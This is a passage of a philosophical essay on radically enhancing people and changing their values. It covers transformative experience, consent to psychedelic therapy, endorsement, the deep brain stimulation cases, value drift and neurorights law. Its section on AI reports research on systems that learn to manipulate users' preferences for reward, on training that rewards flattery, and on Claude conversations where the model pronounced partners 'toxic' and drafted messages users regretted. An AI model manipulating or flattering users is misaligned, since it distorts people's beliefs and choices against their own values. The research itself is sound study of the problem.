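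Paul's own solution is to choose for the sake of revelation. A person can ask whether she wants to discover what life as a vampire is like and who she would become, rather than whether that life would be better. Villiger reports that few philosophers accept this, for three main reasons. First, if the unknown experience could be awful enough to outweigh everything else, it could also outweigh the value of discovery. Second, it is unclear what makes discovery valuable. If it is valuable because of how it feels, she cannot know its value in advance. If it is valuable for some other reason, Paul needs to explain why it should decide the matter. Third, a wish for discovery does not help someone choose between two transformative options. If the clinic offered mathematical genius or a new sense, either would satisfy her curiosity.

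### Asking people who have already changed

Many critics think a person can learn enough from others to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes an example from Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa in which everyone who looks into a mystery box has a good experience that nobody can describe. It seems rational to look, because a person can sometimes know that an experience is good without knowing what it is like.

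Statistics are less helpful when people's experiences vary. The philosopher Sarah Moss imagines that half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who does not know whether she will have an epidural cannot rely on the 50% figure. Similarly, if a clinic reported that 80% of its customers were pleased, but most of them had been unhappy beforehand, a contented woman could not assume that she had an 80% chance of being pleased too.

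Paul accepts that such evidence can sometimes make a choice rational, but thinks it usually makes the choice less authentic. Suppose a woman who wants no children learns that parents are more satisfied with their lives than other people. If she had a child for that reason, she would be putting the data ahead of her own preferences. By the same reasoning, if she chose to become a mathematical genius because an AI model of her brain predicted she would love it, the choice would not be fully her own. Paul makes an exception where the science is very clear. For example, someone who has never tried heroin can authentically refuse it because of what researchers know about its long-term effects.

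This demand for authenticity seems too strict. People often learn about themselves from others. A woman who knows that a friend shares her tastes still uses her own judgement when she trusts the friend's report. Villiger also cites a meta-analysis which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes at least as accurately as their feelings about familiar ones.

The first customers for a radical enhancement would have no experienced guides to ask, as Agar worries. Later customers might not be much better off. If AI made research ten times as fast, a better version might appear every year, and nobody would have lived with the latest one for long. Slower adoption would give later customers better evidence, but only if others had gone first.

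### Giving the future self a share of the decision

Even perfect evidence about how a person's preferences will change does not settle which preferences should count. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Aneri, who is choosing between jobs as a police officer and a conservation officer. Police work would frustrate her now because it allows so little independence. But she knows people tend to adopt the values of their workplace. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her very slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

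Richard Pettigrew's answer is to treat a person as a group of selves with different values. The present self decides for the whole group. For each option, she takes each self's score, multiplies it by that self's weight, and adds up the results.

Suppose staying as she is would be worth 10 both to the woman now and to her unenhanced future self. Changing is worth 2 to her present self, who dislikes the idea, and 12 to her enhanced future self. If her present self has weight *w* and her future self has weight 1 − *w*, changing scores 2*w* + 12(1 − *w*), or 12 − 10*w*. This is more than 10 only if *w* is below 0.2. With equal weights, changing scores 7, so she should stay.

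The calculation can also include uncertainty about her future preferences. If she had a 70% chance of valuing the change at 12 and a 30% chance of valuing it at 4, the future self's expected score would be 9.6, and staying would score higher whatever the weights.

The present self has to decide how much weight each of her selves gets, although she has an interest in the result. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew argues that she has something like a moral duty to her other selves. On his view, she must give some weight to future selves, because they will live with her decision, and perhaps to past selves whose sacrifices put her where she is. She is allowed to favour her present self a little. Pettigrew accepts that these duties don't determine the exact weights.

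The result can depend on how she counts selves. If she counts only two, even a slight preference for her present self gives it more than half the weight, and she should stay. If she has fifty years to live and counts each year as a separate self with equal weight, her present self has 2% of the total, and she should change. To reverse this, she would have to count the present year more than twelve times as heavily as each later one. If she also gave equal weight to her twenty past adult years, and those past selves shared her present values, those values would have 30% of the weight and she should stay. Pettigrew's approach makes these choices explicit but doesn't determine which ones she should make.

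The pace of the change also affects the result. Suppose the change took ten years, and the score she gave it rose by one point a year, from 2 to 12. Across fifty equally weighted yearly selves, the slow change averages 10.9, compared with 11.8 for an overnight one, because more of her selves still hold some of her old values. Both averages are higher than the score for staying. If she had only fifteen years left, the slow change would average 8.3, which is lower than staying, while the overnight one would average 11.3, which is higher. A slow change therefore gives more weight to her present objections, which is an advantage only if those objections deserve it.

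This assumes that 12 points for the enhanced woman are worth as much as 12 points for the woman now. If each of the enhanced woman's points were worth 20% less, the future score would fall to 9.6 and staying would win at any weight. If each were worth 50% more, the score would rise to 18 and changing would win whenever the present self's weight was below 0.5. Pettigrew proposes a method for matching the two selves' scales, but Paul objects that such comparisons may not be meaningful. For example, people with serious illnesses consistently rate their well-being higher than healthy people do when they imagine being ill. The healthy people may be imagining the illness inaccurately, or the patients may have changed what they count as a good life. Matching the scales presumably requires some experiences that both selves value equally, and radical enhancement could leave very few of these.

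Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats future selves like other people. Someone deciding what to become wants to see the future life as her own, not to represent a stranger fairly.

### Whether an adult must defer to her enhanced self

In reply to the comparison between enhancement and growing up, Agar argued that adults who expect no such change need not defer to a superior future self. This reply depends on what gives anyone authority over a life. Responsible parents do not let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, even if the child argues well for it, because the adult the child becomes will be better informed and might reject the choice. Agar explains that adults have authority over their own lives because they have certain rational capacities, even though they sometimes fail to use them.

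In the book passages that Danaher quotes on Philosophical Disquisitions, Agar defines adulthood as the stage at which someone can make "final and decisive plans" about her life, and childhood as the stage that prepares for it. On these definitions, no one has the authority to overrule an adult's basic values, including her possible posthuman successor.

Agar makes an exception for adults who expect to undergo radical enhancement. In his view, they are in the position of children and should judge their present choices by what their enhanced selves will know. This rule cannot help someone who is still deciding. If she plans to enhance, she should defer to her enhanced self, who may well approve, but if she plans to stay as she is, she can ignore that self. The rule therefore supports whichever plan she already has. It also means that once she firmly decided to enhance, she would have to treat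 her marriage and career as provisional, even before any operation.

Danaher objects that Agar comes close to assuming his conclusion by defining adulthood as the stage after which no further change of values is needed. Danaher also doubts that any one period of a life has authority over the others, except in cases such as when an illness destroys someone's ability to decide.

Danaher is right that a definition cannot settle the matter, but a more limited version of Agar's refusal is reasonable. The enhanced woman would know more about both lives because she had lived them, which is a good reason to listen to her if one could. But she would also have different preferences, and her greater knowledge does not show that the choice should be based on them.

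### Learning a value gradually

The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks people can rationally pursue a value they do not yet fully understand, which she calls aspiration. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur cannot yet taste what connoisseurs taste. Her vague idea of what she is missing gives her a provisional reason to keep trying, and her understanding improves as she practises. Callard thinks even parenthood is less abrupt than Paul suggests, because many people spend years thinking and learning about it first.

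The woman at the clinic could aspire to mathematics by taking evening classes. She might find that she loves proofs, or that she only wanted people to admire her. In a similar example of Pettigrew's about values, Giang takes everything seriously but wishes he cared a little more for fun, so he considers spending more time with his friend Gail, who has the balance he wants. If he does, he can see how he likes the change as it happens. An implant that replaced the parts of the brain responsible for mathematics, one of Agar's examples, would give the woman the ability without teaching her why it is worth having.

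Callard's account allows the enhancement itself to be quick, because what matters is how much the woman has learned about the value of mathematics before she commits herself. After ten years as a keen amateur mathematician, she would have a much better idea of what she was asking for, even if the operation then took an afternoon. However, radical enhancement might take her far beyond anything that amateur study could prepare her for.

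The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted that anyone could rationally choose such a change. She thought that a "big decision" changes a person's core beliefs and desires and cannot be reversed, so the person has no stable standard for choosing the best option. People can still act reasonably by changing more gradually and keeping the option to go back, as when a couple unsure about marriage lives together first.

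She contrasted making a big decision with drifting, in which a person makes a series of small choices and sees only afterwards that together they have transformed her life. People often fall in love this way, since the first coffee and the first dinner don't seem important at the time. Someone who drifts never has to choose between two whole lives, but she also never agrees to the one she ends up with. If a clinic got a patient's signature for each of sixty small enhancements but never described where they led, it would have her permission for every step but not for the overall change.

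### What a trial period could teach her

Gradual enhancement could provide some of the knowledge that Paul says is missing. The philosopher Amy Kind argues that a person with a good enough imagination can draw on the experience of babysitting to imagine parenthood. A modest gain in mathematical ability could similarly help someone imagine a larger one. After six months with the modest gain, the woman would know whether her work was more interesting, whether ordinary conversation bored her and whether she still liked her friends.

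She would need time to find these things out. If the clinic made sixty changes an hour apart, she would have sixty chances to withdraw her consent but would learn almost nothing between one change and the next. Some effects might also appear only after several steps combined. In *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019), Carel and Kidd argue that many transformative experiences develop cumulatively over a long period. Good results from the first three steps would therefore be weaker evidence about the tenth than about the fourth.

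Reversing an enhancement may also undo less than it appears to. Paul points out that some experiences are effectively irreversible even when the action can be reversed. A surgeon might remove the implant and return the woman's reasoning to its old level, but she would remember having been able to do more. Her old job, which had satisfied her before, might now feel like a loss.

When someone consents to enhancement in steps, each step may change the person who judges the next. Suppose the first step, an implant, makes a woman slightly more ambitious and slightly less patient with her family. At a review six months later, she might find the second step more attractive than she would have at the start, and be unable to tell how much of that came from what she had learned and how much from changes in her preferences. If she no longer wanted to spend Sundays with her sister, she might have discovered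 that she never enjoyed them, or the implant might have removed the enjoyment.

She could guard against this by writing down beforehand which losses would make her stop, and asking an unenhanced person to help her check for them. This would keep her original values in the decision, but it could stop her from acting on something she had really learned. Repeated consent works best when a step affects mainly her abilities, and worst when it edits her values, because that changes the preferences she would use to review the step.

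### Consent to psychedelic therapy

Doctors already face a milder version of this problem. In psychedelic-assisted therapy, patients receive psychotherapy and take a drug such as psilocybin or LSD under supervision. Many have experiences they find impossible to describe, such as no longer feeling a boundary between themselves and the world. Some also report lasting changes in their values. Jacobs cites an early pooled analysis of psilocybin studies in which 18% of participants said their values had changed for the better and 5% said they had changed for the worse. For relationships, the figures were 25% and 7%.

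In one small trial of psilocybin for quitting smoking, participants had, on average, smoked 18 cigarettes a day and failed to quit seven times. Those who succeeded often said afterwards that quitting, the change they had wanted when they consented, was one of the least important effects of the study.

Researchers have proposed preparing patients better, with quizzes to test their understanding and virtual-reality previews of the experience (Psychiatric News, 2024). Other proposals include warning patients that they may become more spiritual, and arranging for them to talk to people who have had the treatment. Jacobs supports such preparation and thinks it can give patients enough understanding to authorise the treatment. But he doesn't think it can help them choose in line with their values, because they still cannot know what the experience will be like or what they will value afterwards.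 In his view, patients can consent to a leap of faith, but doctors should not call this informed consent in the usual sense.

Jacobs also considers whether speed makes a difference. Long-term psychotherapy can change a person deeply, but therapists can explain new developments as they arise, and a client can stop. Psychedelic therapy may produce comparable change too quickly for this. In *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, Villiger (2024) agrees that people can review their consent during a gradual transformation. A patient has much less control during a psychedelic session. Therapists typically advise patients to surrender to the experience, and Villiger notes in *How to Make Psychedelic-Assisted Therapy Safer* that the drugs reduce patients' capacity to make decisions.

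Slowness is only a partial remedy, however. Jacobs quotes Saks and Golshan, who compare psychoanalysis to a religious conversion. A client may assume that she can go back if she dislikes the result, but once she has changed she may no longer want to.

Villiger nevertheless thinks that many patients can give informed consent to psychedelic therapy, because they know how bad their present condition is. He borrows this argument from Rachel McKinnon's work on gender transition. Many trans people know from experience that they will almost certainly be unhappy if they do not transition, so transition can be a rational choice even if they cannot predict what it will be like. Similarly, someone with severe depression already wants a change in how she sees the world, and she can compare her present suffering with the results of trials. In one meta-analysis, about 57% of patients responded to the treatment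 and 45% went into remission. In studies at two research centres, 0.9% of participants had negative symptoms after their sessions.

These results are preliminary, and they come from carefully screened patients in well-supported trials. The 0.9% figure also measures something different from the 5% whose values changed for the worse. A person could leave a trial with no symptoms and still care less about something she used to love. An enhancement clinic that counted only medical complications would miss this kind of harm.

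Villiger's defence depends on how badly patients are doing, so it does not extend easily to healthy people. He contrasts the depressed patient with another of Paul's examples, a saxophonist blind from birth who is considering surgery that would let him see. The saxophonist has built a good life around sound and touch, and sight might improve that life or ruin it. Villiger even doubts that smokers can typically give informed consent to psychedelic therapy, because many may not be suffering enough from their addiction to justify such an unpredictable treatment.

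A contented forty-year-old considering an operation to make her a mathematical genius is in much the same position as the saxophonist. She could authorise it, and the clinic could honestly tell her that nobody knows whether it would suit her. A small first step would give her better evidence than any interview or virtual-reality preview, provided she had months to live with it and some way to distinguish what she had learned from how she had changed.

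## Does endorsing a change of values make it acceptable?

Endorsement is a person's reflective approval of a trait, desire or change as her own, and it can come before or after the change. Living with a small change for some months helps her judge it only if she can rely on that approval. Relying on it is hardest with value editing, which can change the approval along with the desire.

### Wanting to want something

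The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of endorsement in 1971. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as another cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), someone wants to want to concentrate on her work. If she also wants that desire to be the one that moves her to act, she has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition. He thought nobody counts as a person without such volitions. He called a being that lacks them a wanton, who "does not care about his will" (quoted in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*).

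Frankfurt compared two drug addicts who both want the drug and also want to refuse it. The unwilling addict wants to act on the desire to refuse, while the wanton addict has no preference. For Frankfurt, a person has free will when the desire she acts on is the one she wants to act on, so the unwilling addict lacks free will whenever she acts on the craving.

The woman who dislikes her need to outdo her friends resembles the unwilling addict, and removing the rivalry would give her the will she wants. But the clinic could also end her conflict by removing her dislike of the rivalry, so that she competed happily. Either way, the desires she acts on would match the desires she wants to have, so the match alone cannot show that the clinic respected her. Frankfurt partly recognized this problem. In a passage quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College, he wrote that someone can feel a lack of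 freedom if he knows that the match is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". But the woman would not feel that lack if she never learned that the clinic had removed her dislike.

### Whether any trait is off limits

In *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, DeGrazia (2005) argues that enhancement is unlikely to affect any trait that it would be wrong to change with the person's autonomous consent. He thinks critics who object that enhancement turns someone into "a new person" confuse two kinds of identity. Ending someone's numerical identity would be a grave matter, but a drug that makes a shy man confident alters only his narrative identity, and DeGrazia sees nothing wrong with that in itself.

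DeGrazia considers seven traits that people might think inviolable: psychological style, personality, intelligence, the need for sleep, normal ageing, gender and being *Homo sapiens*. For several of these, he points to similar changes that people already accept. One of his characters, Chris, has had years of psychotherapy and hopes that an antidepressant will make him more outgoing and less inclined to second-guess himself. People applaud such changes when therapy produces them, so DeGrazia sees no reason to call the trait inviolable when a drug does. He admits that he doesn't know how to tell whether ageing is inviolable, but he thinks enhancement would probably delay it rather than abolish it.

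DeGrazia allows some limits. A man who had surgeons lower his intelligence because he thought it would be funny might be showing too little self-respect. A change that cut someone off from reality would be bad for her, and a drastic change of personality could leave her friends unsure how to treat her. He sets aside such drastic changes as unrealistic, but they are the ones that radical enhancement would bring. His list also leaves out moral values. Someone who gives up her shyness can still judge the result by her earlier values, but if she gives up her compassion, she loses part of what she would judge it by.

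In *Identification with Change*, Erik Krag (2023) uses Paul's work on transformative experience to argue against DeGrazia. As Krag describes it, DeGrazia's view is that a person must autonomously identify with the change she chooses. Krag argues that for at least some transformations, she is unlikely to be able to do so. He concludes that many of the traits DeGrazia discusses are inviolable in practice, even if not in principle.

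This objection is weak against changes like the one Chris wants, because he has probably had a few confident evenings and knows roughly what he is asking for. People can also identify with the aim of a change without knowing how the result will feel. A woman who has drunk heavily since her teens may have no idea what adult life is like sober, but she can still wholeheartedly want to be sober. Krag's argument seems much stronger when the aim is unclear, such as when someone asks a clinic for "better values" and lets the clinic choose them. Even then, "inviolable" may be the wrong word for a limit that comes from ignorance, since people could learn more by trying smaller versions of the change.

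### Approval after the change

A clinic would ask its customers afterwards whether they were glad they had the operation. To use invented figures, suppose half of all operations turn out well by the standards patients held beforehand. After a hip replacement, 95% of patients with a good result say they are glad, and so do 20% of those with a bad one. If a patient says she is glad, the chance that her operation went well rises from 50% to 83%.

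Now suppose that a value edit tends to make people content with whatever values it gives them, so that 90% of those with a bad result are glad too. Approval then raises the chance that the result was good only from 50% to 51%. Regret would be more informative, since it would lower that chance to 33%.

A randomised trial would not solve this problem. *Transformative Treatments* (Paul and Healy, 2018) discusses treatments that change people so much that the treated and untreated groups are no longer comparable. If people with edited values rated their lives at nine out of ten and a control group rated theirs at six, the edited group might have better lives or might have come to expect less.

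Later approval still counts for something if the edit didn't change the standards the person uses to judge it. After the clinic removed her feelings of rivalry, the woman could ask whether she was seeing more of her friends and quarrelling with them less, which she had wanted all along. If the clinic had also changed how much she cared about her friends, we would learn much less from her answer.

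### A promise that outlasts its reasons

Someone who approves an edit beforehand has not yet been changed by it, but their approval can bind the later person unfairly, as Parfit's case of the nineteenth-century Russian suggests. In this case, also used in Tobia's experiment, a young nobleman means to give the peasants the land he will inherit but fears that his socialist ideals will fade first. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to revoke the document.

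Parfit thinks the wife might reasonably believe that her middle-aged husband cannot release her from her promise, because she made it to the young man. The husband has not died by Parfit's criterion of identity, since he changed gradually. Talk of an earlier and a later self describes how little the two have in common and which of them she is loyal to.

The promise looks noble partly because many readers sympathise with the young man's ideals. Suppose instead that a young landowner despises the peasants and makes his wife promise never to let him give them land. At fifty, after decades of living among them, he is ashamed of his old opinions and asks her to let him give them land. Few people would want her to refuse. The two young men endorsed their values with equal conviction, so conviction cannot explain why one promise seems more binding than the other.

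Even someone who shares the socialist's politics should ask why he changed his mind. If he grew fond of being rich, the promise works as he intended. But if he learned that the peasants would soon lose the land to moneylenders and that a trust would protect them better, the promise would stop him from using that knowledge to serve his original ideal.

### A patient who chose mania

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a patient in the Netherlands whose doctors had to decide whether to follow the wishes he expressed while manic or those he expressed while competent. The 62-year-old man had advanced Parkinson's disease and had been receiving deep brain stimulation for three years when it made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and was no longer competent to make decisions. A mood stabiliser did not help. When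 the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his judgement returned, but he moved so poorly that he could not leave his bed. No setting preserved both his judgement and his mobility, because the margin between the two states had narrowed as the disease progressed (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017).

The man could live in a nursing home, lucid but severely disabled, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and look after himself. Because the doctors considered him competent when the stimulation was off, they let him decide in that state. He chose the ward, so they had him legally committed.

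The man's approval while manic would have been poor evidence, because mania itself can make people feel delighted with their lives. The doctors relied instead on the approval he gave beforehand, but he gave it while suffering the immobility he wanted to escape, and the dangers of mania may have seemed remote by comparison. Like the nobleman, he was also committing a later self who might object.

Frankfurt and DeGrazia's ideas about endorsement do not fit this case well. When lucid, the man probably did not identify with the manic desires or want them to govern him. He accepted them so that he could move. If a change of values were acceptable only when the person identified with the new ones, the doctors should have refused. It seems more reasonable to say that he could authorise a change he disliked, because both options were bad and nobody had a better claim to choose between them.

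Unlike the nobleman's wife, his doctors could also reverse most of the change and ask him again, because the effects of stimulation usually wear off within a few hours of switching it off. In *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, Meier and D'Sa (2025) propose that doctors do this more widely, by offering to ask patients with stimulators about a medical decision twice, once with the current on and once with it off.

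They illustrate the idea with a fictional patient called Ruth, who has bowel cancer and is competent in both states. With the stimulator on, her mood is low and she prefers a simpler operation that would improve her quality of life but leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove the cancer. Meier and D'Sa suggest five ways to handle such a disagreement:

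- follow the answer she gives in her usual state
- follow her latest answer
- follow her earliest answer
- show her the reasons she gave in the other state, then ask again
- redesign the treatment options until she gives the same answer in both states.

Meier and D'Sa do not recommend one method for every case. Showing a person her own earlier reasons looks the most useful for value edits, because she has to answer them instead of overruling them. But she would always read them with either her original or her edited values, so she could not settle the matter neutrally. Meier and D'Sa also note that patients often cannot separate the effects of stimulation from their own reasoning.

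These checks favour changes that doctors can reverse quickly, even if the changes also begin quickly. If a clinic could switch a value edit off in an afternoon, the woman could compare her opinions with and without it. She couldn't do this after an edit that changed her values permanently over ten years. Meier and D'Sa warn that some effects of stimulation may also become permanent after long use, so a patient who wanted to make the comparison would have to do so early.

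### The pacifist and the pills

A person can endorse every step of a change that she would have rejected as a whole. Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* illustrates this with Gandhi, who refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He then accepts the same sum to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to kill by only 1%, because this hardly seems dangerous and he could give the money to charity.

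Suppose Gandhi is offered pills that each make him 1% more murderous, and he is always comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous than he is now, but no more. He plans to take five pills and stop. But after five, he cares slightly less about pacifism than he did when he made the plan, and he is comfortable taking another five. The same thing happens after ten pills, after fifteen, and so on. He fully approves of each pill when he takes it, and after a hundred he has no reluctance to murder left.

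Alexander's solution is a "Schelling fence", a line that a person commits in advance not to cross. Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if Gandhi took a sixth pill. The commitment has to be hard to undo because, after five pills, Gandhi will want to move the fence to 90%.

Value edits could add up in a similar way. Suppose each edit keeps 95% of a person's current values and is equally likely to affect old and new ones. About 81% of her original values remain after four edits, 77% after five, and 36% after twenty. A rule that at least 80% of the original values must remain would therefore allow only four edits. But the result depends on which values the edits change. After twenty edits, she would have none of her original values left if each edit removed a different twentieth of them, but would keep 95% if every edit changed the same twentieth.

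Spacing out the edits would give her time to notice side effects, but it would not prevent this drift. Twenty edits leave 36% of her original values whether she has one an hour or one a year.

If the rule compared her with a recent version of herself, it would limit how fast her values change but not how much they change in total. For example, if she had to keep 80% of the values she had a year earlier, she could have four edits every year, pass the test each time, and still have only 36% of her original values after five years.

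### Why the original values should count

A fixed limit would also rule out much of what people regard as growing wiser. If everyday life changed a woman's values by 1% a year, then by 43 she would have less than 80% of the values she held at 20, even without any edits. The racist in Fabiano's example might have to give up even more to reform, and his original values seem to deserve no special protection.

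One reason to give a person's original values some authority is that no edit has tampered with them. Even if they are no better than her later values, they record what she cared about before anyone intervened. She could reject edits that conflict with them while still letting experience and argument change them freely. But this treats some causes of change as more acceptable than others, so anyone who defends it has to explain which ones are acceptable.

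Nora Ammann proposes judging a change of values by how it came about, whatever the new values are (cited in Carroll, Foote et al., 2024, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*). In her view, a change is more legitimate the more people direct it themselves and the more they can slow, stop or redirect it.

Her examples are people who come to love jazz. One man suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. A woman joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. A video platform keeps recommending jazz to a third person, who had no particular interest in it, until they become obsessed. The first change seems legitimate and the second does not, although there is nothing wrong with loving jazz. The third is harder to classify. Nobody forced the viewer, but the platform's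 owners were pursuing profit, and compulsive viewing may have made it harder to stop and reflect.

Speed matters on this view because a person cannot change course if the operation is over before she notices any effect. This objection may not always be decisive, since people can have good reasons to commit to something they cannot safely interrupt, such as crossing a bridge where stopping halfway would be dangerous.

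Ammann offers her criteria as a starting point, and Gandhi's case suggests they need an addition. He takes every pill freely and could refuse the next one, but each pill weakens his wish to refuse. The chance to change course protects him only while he still has the values that would make him use it. The racist's reform is different because reflection and experience gave him reasons he could examine at each stage, whereas the pills gave Gandhi no reason to think killing was less bad.

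### AI that can change what people want

Developers usually train AI systems as if people's preferences stay the same, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may be able to change them. A system rewarded for satisfying people may learn to make them easier to satisfy.

In the simplest example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The first exposure is worth minus 100 points by his original preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each further exposure is worth plus 100 by his new ones. A system that maximises his total satisfaction, scoring each step by the preferences he has at the time, will therefore do better by influencing him if it has at least three steps.

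Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences an AI should satisfy, and find a problem with each.

| What the AI aims to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Making the person easier to please can raise the score |
| The person's final preferences | Earlier objections to the influence count for nothing |
| The person's initial preferences | The AI may hold the person to values they have outgrown |
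| The preferences the person would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help the person develop better ones, and harmful influence may still pay |
| Preferences at each moment, with a ban on altering how they would naturally develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Preferences at the present moment only | Quick manipulation may still pay, and the AI is less capable |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
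| Only what every possible version of the person finds at least as good as the AI doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Satisfying final preferences is like relying on approval after an edit. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots comes close to this, because people rate answers after reading them, which can reward flattery and false confidence. Satisfying initial preferences is more like enforcing the nobleman's promise. In an example they adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even after he came to hate it.

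The last rule in the table resembles Meier and D'Sa's search for a treatment that Ruth would choose in both states. It offers strong protection, but it would not help Bob, because his two possible selves disagree too much.

Limiting how far ahead a system plans would not solve the problem either. A system that plans further ahead can discover slow forms of influence that a short-sighted one could not carry out. But a short-sighted system may favour clickbait because it ignores the trust users will lose later. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any simple rule will work. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

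### What conversations with a chatbot show

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such influence in 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. One AI model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A second rated the rest on a four-level scale, from none to severe, for their potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, value judgements or actions. When the researchers compared its ratings with people's, more than 95% were within one level, which is a fairly loose test on such a short scale.

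About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for distorted beliefs. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

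In the severe cases involving value judgements, Claude often acted as a moral judge, calling users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and telling users to leave them, without helping users work out what they wanted from a relationship. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and seldom challenged them. Sharma and colleagues do not treat all deference as harmful, since a person can take advice and still act on her own values.

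The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs, and some had ended relationships or taken other serious steps because of them. In another 0.018%, users appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no user whose value judgements had clearly become distorted. But they could see only one conversation at a time, so they would have missed anyone who did not notice the change or did not mention it to Claude.

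Most of the users who had adopted distorted beliefs kept believing them and expressed no regret. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion were rated positively more often than average. These results are further reason to distrust approval given after a change. Among the rated conversations, potentially distorting ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, and the increase could partly reflect a change in which users left ratings.

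Slow drift would be especially hard to find this way. Suppose a woman talked to an AI coach every day and each conversation changed 0.1% of her values. No single conversation would look alarming, but she would keep less than 80% of her original values after 224 days, and about 69% after a year. To detect this, researchers would need to ask the same people about their values repeatedly over many months and compare their answers with those of similar people who had no coach.

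## What rules could limit the pace, and would they work?

Since 2017, scholars and lawmakers have proposed or enacted several legal protections for the brain and mind, but none of the main ones limits how fast a consenting adult may change. Most deal with changes that other people impose, or with data recorded from the brain. Medicine has closer precedents, because some patients must already wait or get a second opinion before an irreversible operation.

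### Rights against imposed change

In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, Ienca and Andorno (2017) proposed a right to psychological continuity because they worried that brain stimulation and memory editing could disrupt someone's experience of being the same person over time. The right would protect a person's habitual thoughts, preferences and choices from "unconsented modification by third parties". Their examples include a hacker who takes over a patient's brain implant to alter her emotions, and an advertiser who shifts someone's preferences with images they cannot consciously register. They also proposed a broader right to mental integrity, but it would apply only if an intrusion caused harm, so it might not cover the advertiser.

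The right, as Ienca and Andorno word it, covers only changes made without consent, so it would not stop a woman who asked a clinic to rewrite most of her personality in an afternoon. Speed makes no difference either. An advertiser who altered her personality without her consent over ten years would violate the right as surely as a hacker who did it in a minute. Even imposed changes might sometimes be allowed, since Ienca and Andorno leave open whether a state could alter the personalities of persistent violent offenders, as Holmen's gradual scheme would.

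The Neurorights Initiative, a campaign led by the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, proposes a right to personal identity. The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz quotes its wording in *Novel Neurorights* (2022): "Boundaries must be developed to prohibit technology from disrupting the sense of self." This does not mention consent, so it could cover changes that people choose. Bublitz asks whether it would forbid people to merge with digital technology, and whether it would then still be a right or become a duty.

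In *To Be or Not to Be Neuroenhanced?*, a prize-winning master's thesis in human rights, Nogueira de Sá Rosas de Castro (2025) asks whether the law should limit voluntary enhancement to protect identity, and argues for moving towards a right to psychological continuity that is "inalienable and non-renounceable". If patients could not waive the right, clinics could not rely on their signed consent, so this version would limit even the changes people choose. It would also take the decision away from the people it is meant to protect. The thesis treats the existing right to identity as partly a right to change, so courts would have to decide how much change a person may still choose.

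### Chile, UNESCO and the US Congress

Chile was the first country to put such a protection in its constitution. Its Congress adopted the amendment on 14 October 2021, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Neural Rights*. The amendment requires scientific and technological development to respect people's lives and their physical and mental integrity. It also requires the legislature to regulate the use of technology on people, with special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it.

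The Supreme Court applied the amendment on 9 August 2023, when it ruled on a case against the American company Emotiv. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped to initiate the amendment, brought the case over Emotiv's Insight, a wireless headset that records the brain's electrical activity (Cornejo-Plaza et al., 2024). The court held that storing and commercialising Girardi's brain data had violated his integrity and privacy, and ordered Emotiv to delete it. The dispute was about data, so the judges had no reason to consider how much a person may change or how quickly. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* notes that the constitution does not settle which institution supervises information derived from brain activity, or where consumer devices fit. Still, a legislature with a duty to regulate the use of technology on people could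 decide to limit voluntary enhancement.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, comes closer to limiting changes people choose for themselves. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, it is not legally binding, but it calls on states to prohibit direct or indirect pressure to use enhancement, ban enhancement that undermines human dignity, identity or equal opportunity, and publish guidance on acceptable uses. The ban on undermining identity could apply even to someone who wanted the change, but states would have to define "undermine" before they could enforce it. Neither Inside Privacy's account nor a January 2026 brochure from three of UNESCO's national commissions mentions a limit on speed. The brochure does say that nobody should use neurotechnology to optimise the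 performance of healthy children. That would rule out weak transhumanism, which depends on enhancing people in early childhood.

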